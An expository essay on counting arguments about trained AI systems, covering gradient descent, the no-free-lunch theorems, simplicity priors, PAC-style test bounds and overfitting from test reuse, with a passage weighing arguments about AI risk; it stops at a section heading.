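# Why trained systems can succeed although most possible programs fail

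## The argument from failing programs, and the terms needed to judge it

Almost every possible program does nothing useful. A file of random characters usually will not run at all, and one that does run will seldom do anything useful. Modern AI systems are also programs, but engineers do not write them line by line. They set up a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the formula does well on a collection of examples. Only a tiny share of the possible settings work. Some people infer from this that trained systems ought to fail, or ought to fail in some particular way.

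A *neural network* is a formula of this kind, and its adjustable numbers are its *parameters*. With its parameters fixed, the network is a *model*, an ordinary program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as the word "cat". *Training* changes the parameters step by step to improve the model's score on a set of examples, the *training set*. Developers then score the finished model on other examples, the *test set*, which they held back from training. A model *generalises* if it works on cases that training did not use.

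### The missing premise

The argument has three steps:

1. Most possible programs fail at any given task.
2. A trained model is one of the possible programs.
3. So a trained model will probably fail.

The reasoning is sound if we add the premise that training picks a program at random, without regard to whether it works. Without that premise, the rarity of working programs settles very little, because a process that responds to how well programs work may find rare ones repeatedly. An argument that an outcome is unlikely because few of the possibilities have it is called a *counting argument*.

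People on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over this gap years ago in a thread titled *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*. The thread was about Geoff Anders of Leverage Research, who in spring 2011 spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes trying to convince them that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. His argument depended on what an AGI with "almost any goals" would do. One commenter replied that the same form of argument proves that computer programs will crash, because almost any program crashes. The thread also included the parallel argument that books must be gibberish, because almost any string of characters is.

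A defender of the argument accepted the parallel with computer programs, which do crash. A critic replied that a program chosen at random tells us very little about real ones, because intelligent people select the programs that get used. The other side granted most of this, agreeing that most programs crash but users never see those because programmers test and modify them until they stop crashing. The dispute then moved from the share of programs that crash to testing, and whether anyone could debug an AI that modifies itself or one whose first run might already be dangerous.

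In *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), SE Gyges finds the same form of argument in several otherwise unrelated disputes. The model case is creationism. Creationists count the possible states of something in biology, such as the sequences of a protein, estimate that only a tiny share function (figures like 1 in 10⁷⁷ or 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ circulate), and conclude that chance could never have found one that does. Gyges objects that evolution is not random, even though mutation is. Organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, and each generation starts from what survived the last. The creationist instead calculates the probability of the whole result appearing at once. Working proteins also tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins for perceiving red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so a lineage that has one can reach the other without starting from scratch.

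Gyges then turns to computing, starting with the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Gyges argues that the theorems would rule out useful search only if people's actual problems were drawn at random from that set. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing it requires grows beyond any feasible amount. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a fifteen-minute conversation, which has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges answers that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would produce, and that the same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect.

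This answers the illustration better than it answers the proof. The theorem is about the task of taking samples of situations paired with behaviours and finding a program below a fixed length that picks suitable behaviours more often than chance would. The number of possible conversations does not by itself determine how hard that task is. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed, and that it ignores how any particular learning method favours some programs over others. So here too the problem is an assumption about what the learner faces and how it chooses, though it is harder to spot than in the creationist case.

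Gyges mainly argues against the claim that an AI's goals will almost certainly be hostile because most possible goals are. The comparison with creationism has a limit, because showing that training is not a blind draw removes one reason to expect failure without giving a reason to expect success. Gyges makes the same point about evolution, which can go uphill only where the ground is smooth enough and cannot jump up a cliff. How smooth the ground is for a particular task is an empirical question.

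### What "a random program" means

Even a blind draw has no definite odds until someone specifies how the draw works. The LessWrong post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on which of three reasonable readings of "at random" one uses. If one picks two random points on the circle and joins them, the probability is 1/3. If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If one picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the chord's midpoint, the probability is 1/4.

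A commenter raised the same difficulty about programs under another LessWrong post, *against instrumental convergence*, which argues that few possible minds would seek power or resist being switched off. The commenter wrote that for any claim about what a random program does, one can construct a distribution that makes the claim true. The author doubted that the choice of distribution mattered much, but suggested starting with all Turing machines (idealised computers), weighting them by length, discarding those that fail some simple test such as classifying a set of cat pictures, and drawing from the rest.

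The choice of programming language can matter a great deal, as David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) proved in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*. They compared two minimal languages, the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, which can express exactly the same computations. For each language, they counted all programs of a given size equally and asked what share is certain to halt, regardless of the order in which a computer carries out the steps. As the size grows, the share tends to 1 in the lambda calculus and to 0 in combinatory logic. A long random program in combinatory logic almost certainly contains any given fragment, including ones that can run forever, whereas one in the lambda calculus almost certainly lacks any given self-contained fragment. Some translations between the languages preserve halting, but translating into combinatory logic makes programs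 much longer, so the programs of size *n* in one language don't correspond to the programs of size *n* in the other.

*Random sampling* means drawing a program from a stated probability distribution without looking at how well it works. One much-studied distribution favours short programs by giving a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

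Learning methods favour some rules over others. Suppose the training examples pair 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and 5 with 10. Doubling fits them, but so does "double the number, unless it is 7, in which case answer 0", and so do infinitely many other rules. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training examples, and a *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards rules with short descriptions. A learner with no inductive bias would have no basis for predicting that 7 gives 14.

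### Four ways of arriving at a program

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 candidate programs work. One blind draw, with every candidate equally likely, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a program that works. In AI, the counterpart is a neural network whose parameters still have their random starting values. Gyges calls the odds of such a network doing anything useful "astronomically poor".

*Guess and check* draws programs at random until one passes a test, without using the failures to guide later draws. With a perfect test, it always succeeds eventually. If 1 program in 100,000 works and each failed candidate goes back into the pool, the search takes 100,000 draws on average. It has about a 63% chance of finishing within that number and a 99% chance of finishing within roughly 460,000. The rarity of working programs therefore affects how long the search takes, but not whether the result works.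 If only 1 program in 10⁷⁷ worked, a computer that tested a billion candidates a second would need vastly longer than the age of the universe.

*Selection* means keeping, discarding or changing candidates according to their scores. In step-by-step selection, each round starts from a candidate that already scores fairly well, alters it slightly and keeps the alteration if the score does not fall. This requires a score that gives partial credit. If 999,990 candidates all score zero and the other 10 score full marks, the score does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless case, so the search can only guess.

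Developers also choose among finished models by training several, scoring each one on tests (an *evaluation*) and keeping the best. There may be only a few candidates, but none is a program picked at random, because training has already shaped each one. A single AI system can involve random starting values, then training, then a choice between the results.

It is tempting to file training itself under selection among random variants. The author of *against instrumental convergence* pictures it that way for AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In this picture a random modification makes AlphaZero seek more computing power, the modified version plays the original, and it loses and gets discarded. But AlphaZero learned by *gradient descent*, as nearly all neural networks do, and gradient descent works differently. It starts with one model and a *loss*, a number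 that measures the model's error. Calculus shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. The method then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In symbols, the parameters *x* follow

d*x*/d*t* = −α∇*U*(*x*),

where *U* is the loss, ∇*U* its gradient and α the learning rate, which sets the speed. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the slopes from a few examples at a time. Chance enters through the starting values and through the order of the examples. At no point does the method generate a batch of random variants and throw away the losers.

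The two procedures are nonetheless closely related. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a scheme that relies on random variation. The scheme adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve of width σ, to each parameter of a single network. It accepts the change if the loss does not rise, and accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ*U*) if the loss rises by Δ*U*, so a larger β makes the rule stricter. The paper proves that as the changes become very small, the average over many runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Under the strictest rule, which rejects any rise in the loss, the average still moves in the direction of steepest descent, but its speed does not depend on how steep the slope is.

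Their simulations showed that the match also holds for changes of ordinary size. For small changes, then, mutation and selection is a fair model of where gradient descent goes on average, although any single run also moves randomly. The proof does not cover more elaborate schemes in which populations of networks interact. It describes the path the parameters take but does not establish how much computation each method needs to follow it.

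### What a pass costs and what it is worth

The example so far assumed a perfect test, but real tests pass some faulty candidates, called *false positives*. Suppose the test passes all 10 working programs and also 1 in every 1,000 of the faulty ones, which makes about 1,000 false positives. Guess and check now finishes far sooner, after about 990 draws on average, but 99 times in 100 it finishes with a faulty program.

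How hard it is to find a program that passes the test is therefore a separate question from how that program will behave on new cases, and evidence on one does not settle the other. Gyges's points about evolution mainly concern the first question, since they explain how a process can reach something rare without trying everything. The answer to the second depends on the test and on which of the passing programs the process tends to find.

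The boldest claim in *Against instrumental convergence* is that a search for minds that can run a paperclip factory will find minds that run one just well enough to pass the test. A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, did not come from anything like a uniform search over Go programs. The author replied that AlphaZero still counts as a random program from among those that play Go well, because the search, though not uniform, was not intentional enough for the difference to matter.

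That reply leaves out inductive bias. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use a parody to argue that if training were close to a uniform draw from everything that fits the training set, neural networks would always memorise their examples and never generalise. Many plainly do generalise. With the numbers above, a uniform draw from the 1,010 programs that pass the test yields a faulty one 99 times in 100, but a process that favours each working program over each faulty one by 10,000 to 1 yields a working one 99 times in 100 from the same programs.

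## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A learner that favours working programs by 10,000 to 1 will nearly always end up with one, but something has to give it that preference. The no-free-lunch theorems limit where the preference can come from. When results are averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally, no preference does better than any other. Some people conclude from this that no general-purpose learning method can work. There are two main theorems, one about learning from examples and one about searching for the best of many options.

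### Learning from examples

Wolpert (1996) proved the theorem for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs and a true rule that gives each input a label. A learner sees the labels of some inputs, called the training set, and predicts the labels of the rest. The share of these predictions that are wrong is its *off-training-set error*. The average of this error over all possible true rules, weighted equally, is the same for every learner. It is 1/2 with two labels and (*k* − 1)/*k* with *k* labels, the same as random guessing.

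Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal, and a variant of their example is small enough to work through. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless. Three such features (three bits) make 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose the learner has tried five kinds:

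- cold, dull, odourless: not tasty
- cold, dull, smelly: not tasty
- cold, bright, odourless: not tasty
- hot, dull, odourless: tasty
- hot, bright, smelly: tasty

Eight rules agree with these five labels, one for each way of labelling the three untried kinds. Each untried kind is tasty under four of the rules and not tasty under the other four, so any prediction about it is right under half of them. Whatever the learner predicts, it therefore gets an average of 1.5 out of 3 right across the eight rules. The same is true of a learner that predicts the opposite, or one that ignores the data.

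Instead of weighting the rules equally, we can weight each one by the length of its shortest description using only the words *hot*, *bright*, *smelly*, *and*, *or* and *not*. Each word in that description halves the rule's weight, and brackets don't count.

| Tasty if the bowl is | Cold, bright, smelly | Hot, dull, smelly | Hot, bright, odourless | Words | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
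| hot | no | yes | yes | 1 | 87.4% |
| hot or (bright and smelly) | yes | yes | yes | 5 | 5.5% |
| hot and (bright or not smelly) | no | no | yes | 6 | 2.7% |
| hot and (smelly or not bright) | no | yes | no | 6 | 2.7% |
| (hot and not smelly) or (bright and smelly) | yes | no | yes | 8 | 0.7% |
| (hot and not bright) or (bright and smelly) | yes | yes | no | 8 | 0.7% |
| hot and ((bright and smelly) or not (bright or smelly)) | no | no | no | 10 | 0.2% |
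| (bright and smelly) or (hot and not (bright or smelly)) | yes | no | no | 10 | 0.2% |

Someone who predicts that hot bowls are tasty is now right about 95% of the time on the untried kinds, and someone who predicts the opposite is right about 5% of the time, so the two no longer tie.

These weights depend on the vocabulary. If we add a word, "zab", that means exactly the last rule in the table, the second rule shrinks to "hot or zab", the seventh to "hot and zab", and the rules between them get shorter too. With the new weights, the prediction that hot bowls are tasty is again right exactly half the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the underlying difficulty in 1954, which is that past data always contain several patterns that one could continue. The choice of vocabulary matters less on large problems, because translating from one general-purpose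 programming language to another adds only a fixed number of bits, however long the rule is.

The tie also depends on how one counts errors. Wolpert pointed out in a working paper that it breaks for squared error. In the oatmeal example, if tasty is 1 and not tasty is 0, then under equal weights, answering 0 or 1 for an untried bowl gives an average squared error of 1/2, while answering 0.5 gives 1/4. Answering 0.5 does better whatever the data were, so its advantage doesn't come from learning.

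When each prediction counts as either right or wrong, the theorem also applies to methods of choosing between learners. In *cross-validation*, a researcher hides part of the training data, checks which of several learners predicts it best, and uses that one. Anti-cross-validation uses the learner that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible rules, the two methods perform equally well.

### Searching for the best option

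Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. There is a finite set of options, and each has a cost from a finite set of values. A search method tries options one at a time and sees only their costs. Repeat visits do not count, so after *m* trials the method has a list of *m* costs, and one may judge it by any measure that depends only on that list. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ and any list *d*,

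Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sums run over every possible assignment *f* of costs to options.

The reason is the same as for the oatmeal. If all assignments of values to options are equally likely, the values seen so far carry no information about an untried option, so it makes no difference which one the method tries next. A method that always moves towards worse options needs as many tries, on average, to find the best one as a method that moves towards better options. The theorem does not cover running time or methods that use more than the values of the options they have tried, such as those that discard whole groups of options after examining a partial solution.

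Equal weights guarantee the tie, but some unequal weights also produce it. Igel and Toussaint (2004) gave the exact condition in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. All methods tie if, and only if, every assignment of scores to options is as likely as any other assignment made by shuffling those scores among the options. Step-by-step improvement relies on similar options tending to have similar scores, and under this condition they have no such tendency.

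Igel and Toussaint add that only a negligible share of all possible sets of problems are unaffected by shuffling. That is itself a counting argument, so it shows little about real problems. Their more important claim is that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this symmetry, which needs evidence because it is a claim about the world.

### What the uniform average contains

Some of that evidence comes from examining which datasets an equal-weight average includes. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of *n* yes/no labels, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* − *k* bits. So the share of strings that can be compressed by *k* bits or more is below 2¹⁻ᵏ. For 30 bits, that is less than 1 in 500 million, however long the strings are. Nearly every dataset in the average is therefore noise, and under equal weighting, someone who had seen a million 1s in a row would still have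 to treat the next label as a coin flip. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) draw the usual textbook conclusion that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a theorem. They start from the fact that anyone with a good classifier can compress labels by storing the classifier with a short code that corrects its mistakes. The better the predictions, the shorter the code. Random labels cannot be compressed much, so any classifier that predicts them well must itself take up about as much space as it saves.

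The theorem measures predictions by *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Equal guesses among *C* labels score ln *C*, and lower is better. For *n* inputs with uniformly random labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* satisfies

CE(*p*) ≥ ln *C* − (ln 2 / *n*) × (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + log₂(1/δ) + *c*),

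where *K*(*p*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier and *c* is a small constant. With 100 million random yes/no labels and a classifier that a million bits can describe, the score can be at most about 1% better than guessing. This covers the labels in the training set too. Wolpert's learners may fit the training data perfectly and then fail elsewhere, whereas a classifier of limited size cannot even fit a large enough set of random labels.

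Real datasets are very different from these draws. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary file compressor to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, counting the program that unpacks it. The same data in shuffled order took 837 megabytes. If all datasets of that size were equally likely, the probability of getting one that compresses so well would be below 10 to the power −1,292,913,987.

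They did the same with labels, which the theorem is about. They trained small networks to predict the labels of various tables and of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed the networks and used their predictions to encode the labels. Together, the encoded labels, the compressed network and the code to run it took less space than the plain list of labels for both photograph collections and most of the tables.

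Goldblum and colleagues took networks designed for photographs and fed them tables about matters such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. The networks still predicted well on new rows. This is evidence against the claim, often based on the no-free-lunch theorems, that each kind of problem needs a specially designed method.

Another test combined two image networks, the small GoogLeNet and the large ViT. GoogLeNet scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 against ViT's 72.0%, but on the much bigger ImageNet it scored 69.8% against ViT's 81.1%. A weighted mix of the two, with a penalty for relying on ViT, scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the mix scored 72.0%, below the 75.2% that GoogLeNet scored alone.

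The learners are also biased toward simplicity. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that need longer formulas. This bias could have come from the human text GPT-3 was trained on, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, with random parameters and no training. They had it generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it through repetition, so 010101… scores 2. The sequences from untrained GPT-2 averaged about 98.00, slightly below the 98.36 average for uniformly random sequences.

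The gap is tiny, but with so many samples, chance cannot explain it. Trained versions of GPT-2 averaged between 46 and 61. The preference for repetition therefore exists before training, but training supplies nearly all of its strength. Repetition is also only one narrow kind of simplicity.

These results rule out the uniform average as a description of the datasets tested. They cannot show that the next dataset will also be simple, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such facts about the world mathematically. The sample is also favourable, because researchers tend to keep and share datasets they can learn something from.

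### How large the advantage of simplicity is

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked what a learner gains if real problems favour short descriptions. They replaced the equal weights with the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives shorter programs more weight and assigns each labelling the total weight of the programs that produce it.

Lattimore and Hutter first show that learners no longer all have the same average error when rules with shorter programs get more weight. Their example is a learner that sees all but a fixed number of the labels. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it uses a method that does no worse than chance. The rule "always 1" has a short program, so it keeps at least a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are. The rules that give 1 everywhere except on some of the hidden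 inputs lose their weight as the number of inputs grows, because their programs have to specify where the exceptions are. The learner's average error therefore falls below 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only some advantage, however small.

A much stronger guarantee holds for a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training labels. If a small share θ of *n* inputs have labels, and the inputs are easy to describe, the learner's error is at most roughly 2*K*/(θ*n*), where *K* is the complexity of the true rule in bits. With 100 million inputs, labels for 1% of them and a rule of 10,000 bits, the error is at most about 2%.

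No computer can run the learner exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The learner also needs training inputs that are well spread. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen four-bit inputs, each labelled with its first bit. If the learner is trained only on the first eight, from 0000 to 0111, every label is 0, so it predicts 0 for the other eight and gets them all wrong. If a coin toss decides whether each input is used for training, the learner will very likely find the true rule.

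Simplicity helps much less with search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved that some search methods perform better than others on average when simple ways of scoring the options are more likely and there are enough options. But they also proved that, with any method, the expected number of trials needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options.

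In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one option scores 1 and all the others score 0. A very short program can describe such a problem, because it only has to specify where the needle is, which takes about 20 bits for a million options. But a failed trial rules out only the option tried, so if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere among a million options, every method needs about 500,000 trials on average. Shuffling the scores among the options only moves the needle, so the set of all such problems meets Igel and Toussaint's condition even though every problem in it is simple. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Schumacher, Vose and Whitley's general conclusion from 2001 that whether all methods tie does not depend on whether the set of problems is compressible.

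The bound may be very weak, because the expected number of trials grows in proportion to the number of options but the constant of proportionality can be tiny. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, the proof guarantees only that the expected number of trials is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the number of options. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider the result mainly theoretical. Still, it shows that a short description does not make an optimum easy to find. A searcher needs failed attempts to provide information about better ones.

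### What justifies the preference

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that he uses the equal-weight average as a tool for proving things about other distributions, not because he believes the world is uniform. His central result is a formula for the probability that a search method reaches a given score. The formula multiplies the probability of meeting each problem by the probability that the method reaches the score on it, then adds up the products. The first factor depends only on the world and the second only on the method. Success therefore requires a match between the two, and claiming a match requires knowing something about the world.

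Knowing that some problems are more likely than others is not enough to justify choosing one method over another. For every distribution of problems that suits one method, another suits its rival, and the methods perform equally well when averaged over all distributions with equal weight. Wolpert and Macready pointed out in 1997 that structure in a problem justifies a method only if someone knows the structure and chooses the method accordingly. Wolpert answers Lattimore and Hutter in the same way. They assumed a distribution that favours short programs and found that some learners do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems.

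Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert needs a reason to weight all distributions equally when he averages over them, just as he needed one to weight all rules equally, and that he has given neither. Their objection seems right. It defeats the claim that all learners are equally good, but it does not show that any particular learner is better.

The past success of simple rules doesn't by itself justify expecting them to succeed again, because that inference assumes that new situations will resemble earlier ones, and this assumption needs justifying too. David Hume made this argument in 1748 about the belief that the future will resemble the past. It also applies to Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* call the assumption behind the theorems "absurd when applied to any real world situations", since people know what real situations are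 like from experience. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends Hume's argument to methods for checking assumptions, because any procedure for deciding whether one's assumptions are adequate is also something that somebody had to choose.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves argue that nobody has to show that the universe as a whole is suited to learning. They start from the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that Hume moved too quickly from "every inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every inference needs". A doctor and an engineer, for example, each rely on particular assumptions about the problem at hand.

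Many standard learning methods work this way because they take both data and a *model*, which in statistics means a set of candidate rules, supplied here by the user. In the oatmeal example, suppose the user allows only rules that are constant or depend on a single feature. Only one candidate, "hot", then fits the five labels. The prediction is guaranteed to be right if the true rule is in the user's set, but not otherwise.

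Learning theory provides conditional guarantees of this kind, which are enough to explain why cross-validation is more sensible than anti-cross-validation, but they do not solve Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that each local assumption needs support from further evidence, which brings in further assumptions, but they think this is closer to how real inquiry works than demanding one principle about all of nature.

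William Dembski and Robert Marks, who defend intelligent design, drew a stronger conclusion from the need for a match. If blind guessing succeeds with probability *p* and a search succeeds with probability *q*, they say the search contains log₂(*q*/*p*) bits of *active information*. A search that succeeds half the time where a blind guess would succeed 1 time in 100,000 contains about 15.6 bits. They argue that these bits must come from outside the search, a principle they call conservation of information. English had earlier used that phrase, in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, for a purely statistical property of search.

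The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a uniform distribution is a modelling assumption, and a bad one for biology. Under that assumption, a single mutation would do as much damage on average as replacing the whole genome at random. The number of bits measures how far a search outperforms blind guessing. Ordinary physical regularities, such as similar genomes producing similar organisms, can explain that advantage, so the measurement is not evidence that anyone put the information there.

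### What follows for one trained system

The search theorem has little bearing on how a hospital's neural network was trained to detect tumours in scans. The theorem covers methods that use only the scores of the options they have tried, whereas gradient descent also uses slopes. It also holds only when a problem is as likely as any version of it with the scores shuffled among the options. In a shuffled problem, the effect of one small change to the parameters would not help predict the effect of the next.

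The learning theorem does not imply that the network will fail on the next scan. That would follow if every labelling of the unseen scans were equally likely, but then a radiologist would do no better than chance either. Nor does the theorem imply that two methods must do equally well on scans. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) makes the general point that where learning is possible at all, the theory allows one common method to always beat another. For example, always predicting the more common label beats always predicting the rarer one.

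The theorem does rule out proving, from the training data alone, that the network will be right about scans it has not seen. Two networks can agree on every training scan and disagree on every other one, just as the first and last rules in the oatmeal table agree on all five bowls tried and on none of the rest. A reason to trust one of them must include an assumption connecting the seen cases to the unseen ones. The assumption might be that the true rule is simple and training favours simple rules, or that future scans will come from the same source as the test scans.

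The usual statistical guarantees rely on the second assumption. They hold the true rule fixed and bound how often a random training set would mislead the learner, counting errors on all inputs from the source, including ones already seen. Wolpert instead holds the training set fixed, averages over the possible true rules, and counts only errors on unseen inputs. The two sets of results concern different quantities, so both can be correct. The hospital's staff can usefully investigate whether the assumption holds, for example by checking whether the new scans come from the same type of machine.

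## What passing a test proves about a program

If future cases come from the same source as the test cases, a program's success on the test is evidence about how it will do in use. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests and on how many programs had a chance to pass.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on more than 1% of cases, and someone tests it on cases drawn independently from the same source. The program gets each one right with probability below 0.99, so it passes all of *m* tests with probability below 0.99ᵐ. For 690 tests, that probability is less than 1 in 1,000.

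If a search covers a million programs that err on just over 1% of cases, about a thousand of them will pass 690 tests by luck, and the search may return any of these. More tests solve the problem. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So if each of *N* programs, fixed in advance, errs on more than a share *e* of cases, then

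P(at least one passes *m* tests) ≤ *N*(1 − *e*)ᵐ.

For a million programs and an error of 1%, 2,100 tests bring this probability below 1 in 1,000. To keep it below some risk δ in general, the number of tests must be at least

*m* = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / −ln(1 − *e*).

The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate programs, so enormous lists of candidates are manageable. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, a number with 302 digits. If each string is a candidate program, about 70,000 tests are enough to limit to 0.1% the chance that any program with an error rate above 1% passes them all. Squaring the number of candidates to 2²⁰⁰⁰ only about doubles the number of tests, to 139,000.

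This guarantee covers whichever passing program the search returns. In the earlier example with 1,010 passing programs, nearly all of them faulty, the result depended on which ones the search favoured. With enough tests, almost certainly no faulty program would pass, so even a search that favoured faulty programs would have none to return. But the guarantee holds only if the list of programs doesn't depend on the tests. Someone who had already seen the tests could add a program that stores their answers and fails on everything else.

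Results of this form belong to the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the permitted error, here 1%, and "probably" to the permitted risk, here 0.1%. Valiant also required the learner to find its rule in a reasonable amount of computing time, which counting candidates does not ensure.

In 1987, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected this theory with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. There are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ programs of at most *b* bits. So if a learner reliably finds a program much shorter than the list of labels it has to fit, it has chosen from a small enough set for the bound to apply.

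Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that this proof works because there are few short programs, and that any other small set would do as well. He therefore rejects the common view that it proves simpler rules are more likely to be right. Suppose we number all programs from shortest to longest and allow only those whose number is *p* to the power *p*ᵖ, where *p* is a prime no larger than the number of tests. The program for *p* = 7 is already about 2.3 million bits long. Yet with 1,000 tests there are only 168 such programs, and the probability that any of them with an error rate above 1% passes every test is below 1%.

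A program's description must be short in some code that people fixed before seeing the tests. These programs do have short descriptions, such as "the program for *p* = 7", but Shalizi notes that a random set of about the same size would also work. We can identify each program in any list of *N* programs by its position, which takes about log₂ *N* bits, however long and complicated the programs are. As with the invented word "zab" in the oatmeal example, the mathematics does not favour one code over another.

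### Choosing among models with one test set

Few models get every test item right, so developers usually compare their scores. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far a measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one. Combining it with the union bound gives a margin for a whole group. If someone fixes *K* models beforehand and scores them all on the same *n* items, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

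√(ln(2*K*/δ) / 2*n*)

of the true accuracy. For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Models fixed beforehand | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 18.7 |

Trying many models makes the measured accuracies only slightly less reliable, although the top scorer's result tends to be too high. If 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 81.3%. Testing the top scorer once on new items removes this bias.

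Test scores become less reliable when developers use them to adjust the model and then test again on the same items. Suppose that each time a developer learns only whether the new model beat the previous best. There is one possible first model, but two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on. Over 1,000 rounds, the developer builds 1,000 of nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models. Because the test results determine which ones get built, the union bound has to cover all the possible models, and the margin rises from 2.3 points to 18.7.

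In the worst case, reusing the same test can produce a perfect score without any ability to answer new questions. Suppose someone submits random answers to a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, then changes one answer at a time, keeping each change only if the score rises. After about 10,000 submissions the score is 100%, but the list of answers is useless for any new question.

Ordinary model-building is less extreme. Goldblum and colleagues found that using cross-validation to choose among many learning methods caused little overfitting, so the chosen method did nearly as well on new data as on the data used to choose it. They think this helps explain why Recht and colleagues saw a lack of overfitting in 2019 to the test sets of popular benchmarks, which researchers had reused for years. The 18.7 points are therefore a limit on the damage repeated tuning could do, and researchers have to measure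 the actual damage in each case.

Weng (2021), in *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them*, complains that researchers train many networks and report only the "luckiest". A network with ten design settings, each with three possible values, has 59,049 combinations. Trying each with 20 sets of random starting values would mean training more than a million networks. Weng compares publishing only the best result to a teacher reporting only the best student's exam score, and wants researchers to report the average and spread of errors across all the networks they trained.

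If researchers select a network on one set of examples and keep a separate set for the final test, a single score on that untouched test set is a fair estimate for the selected network, however many others they discarded. Weng therefore goes too far in arguing that any such selection is technically flawed. But the score doesn't fairly estimate what someone else will get by running the same training method once, and for that the full spread is the right thing to report. If researchers selected on the test set itself, readers also need to know how many networks they tried, because the margin depends on it.

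### When networks can fit anything

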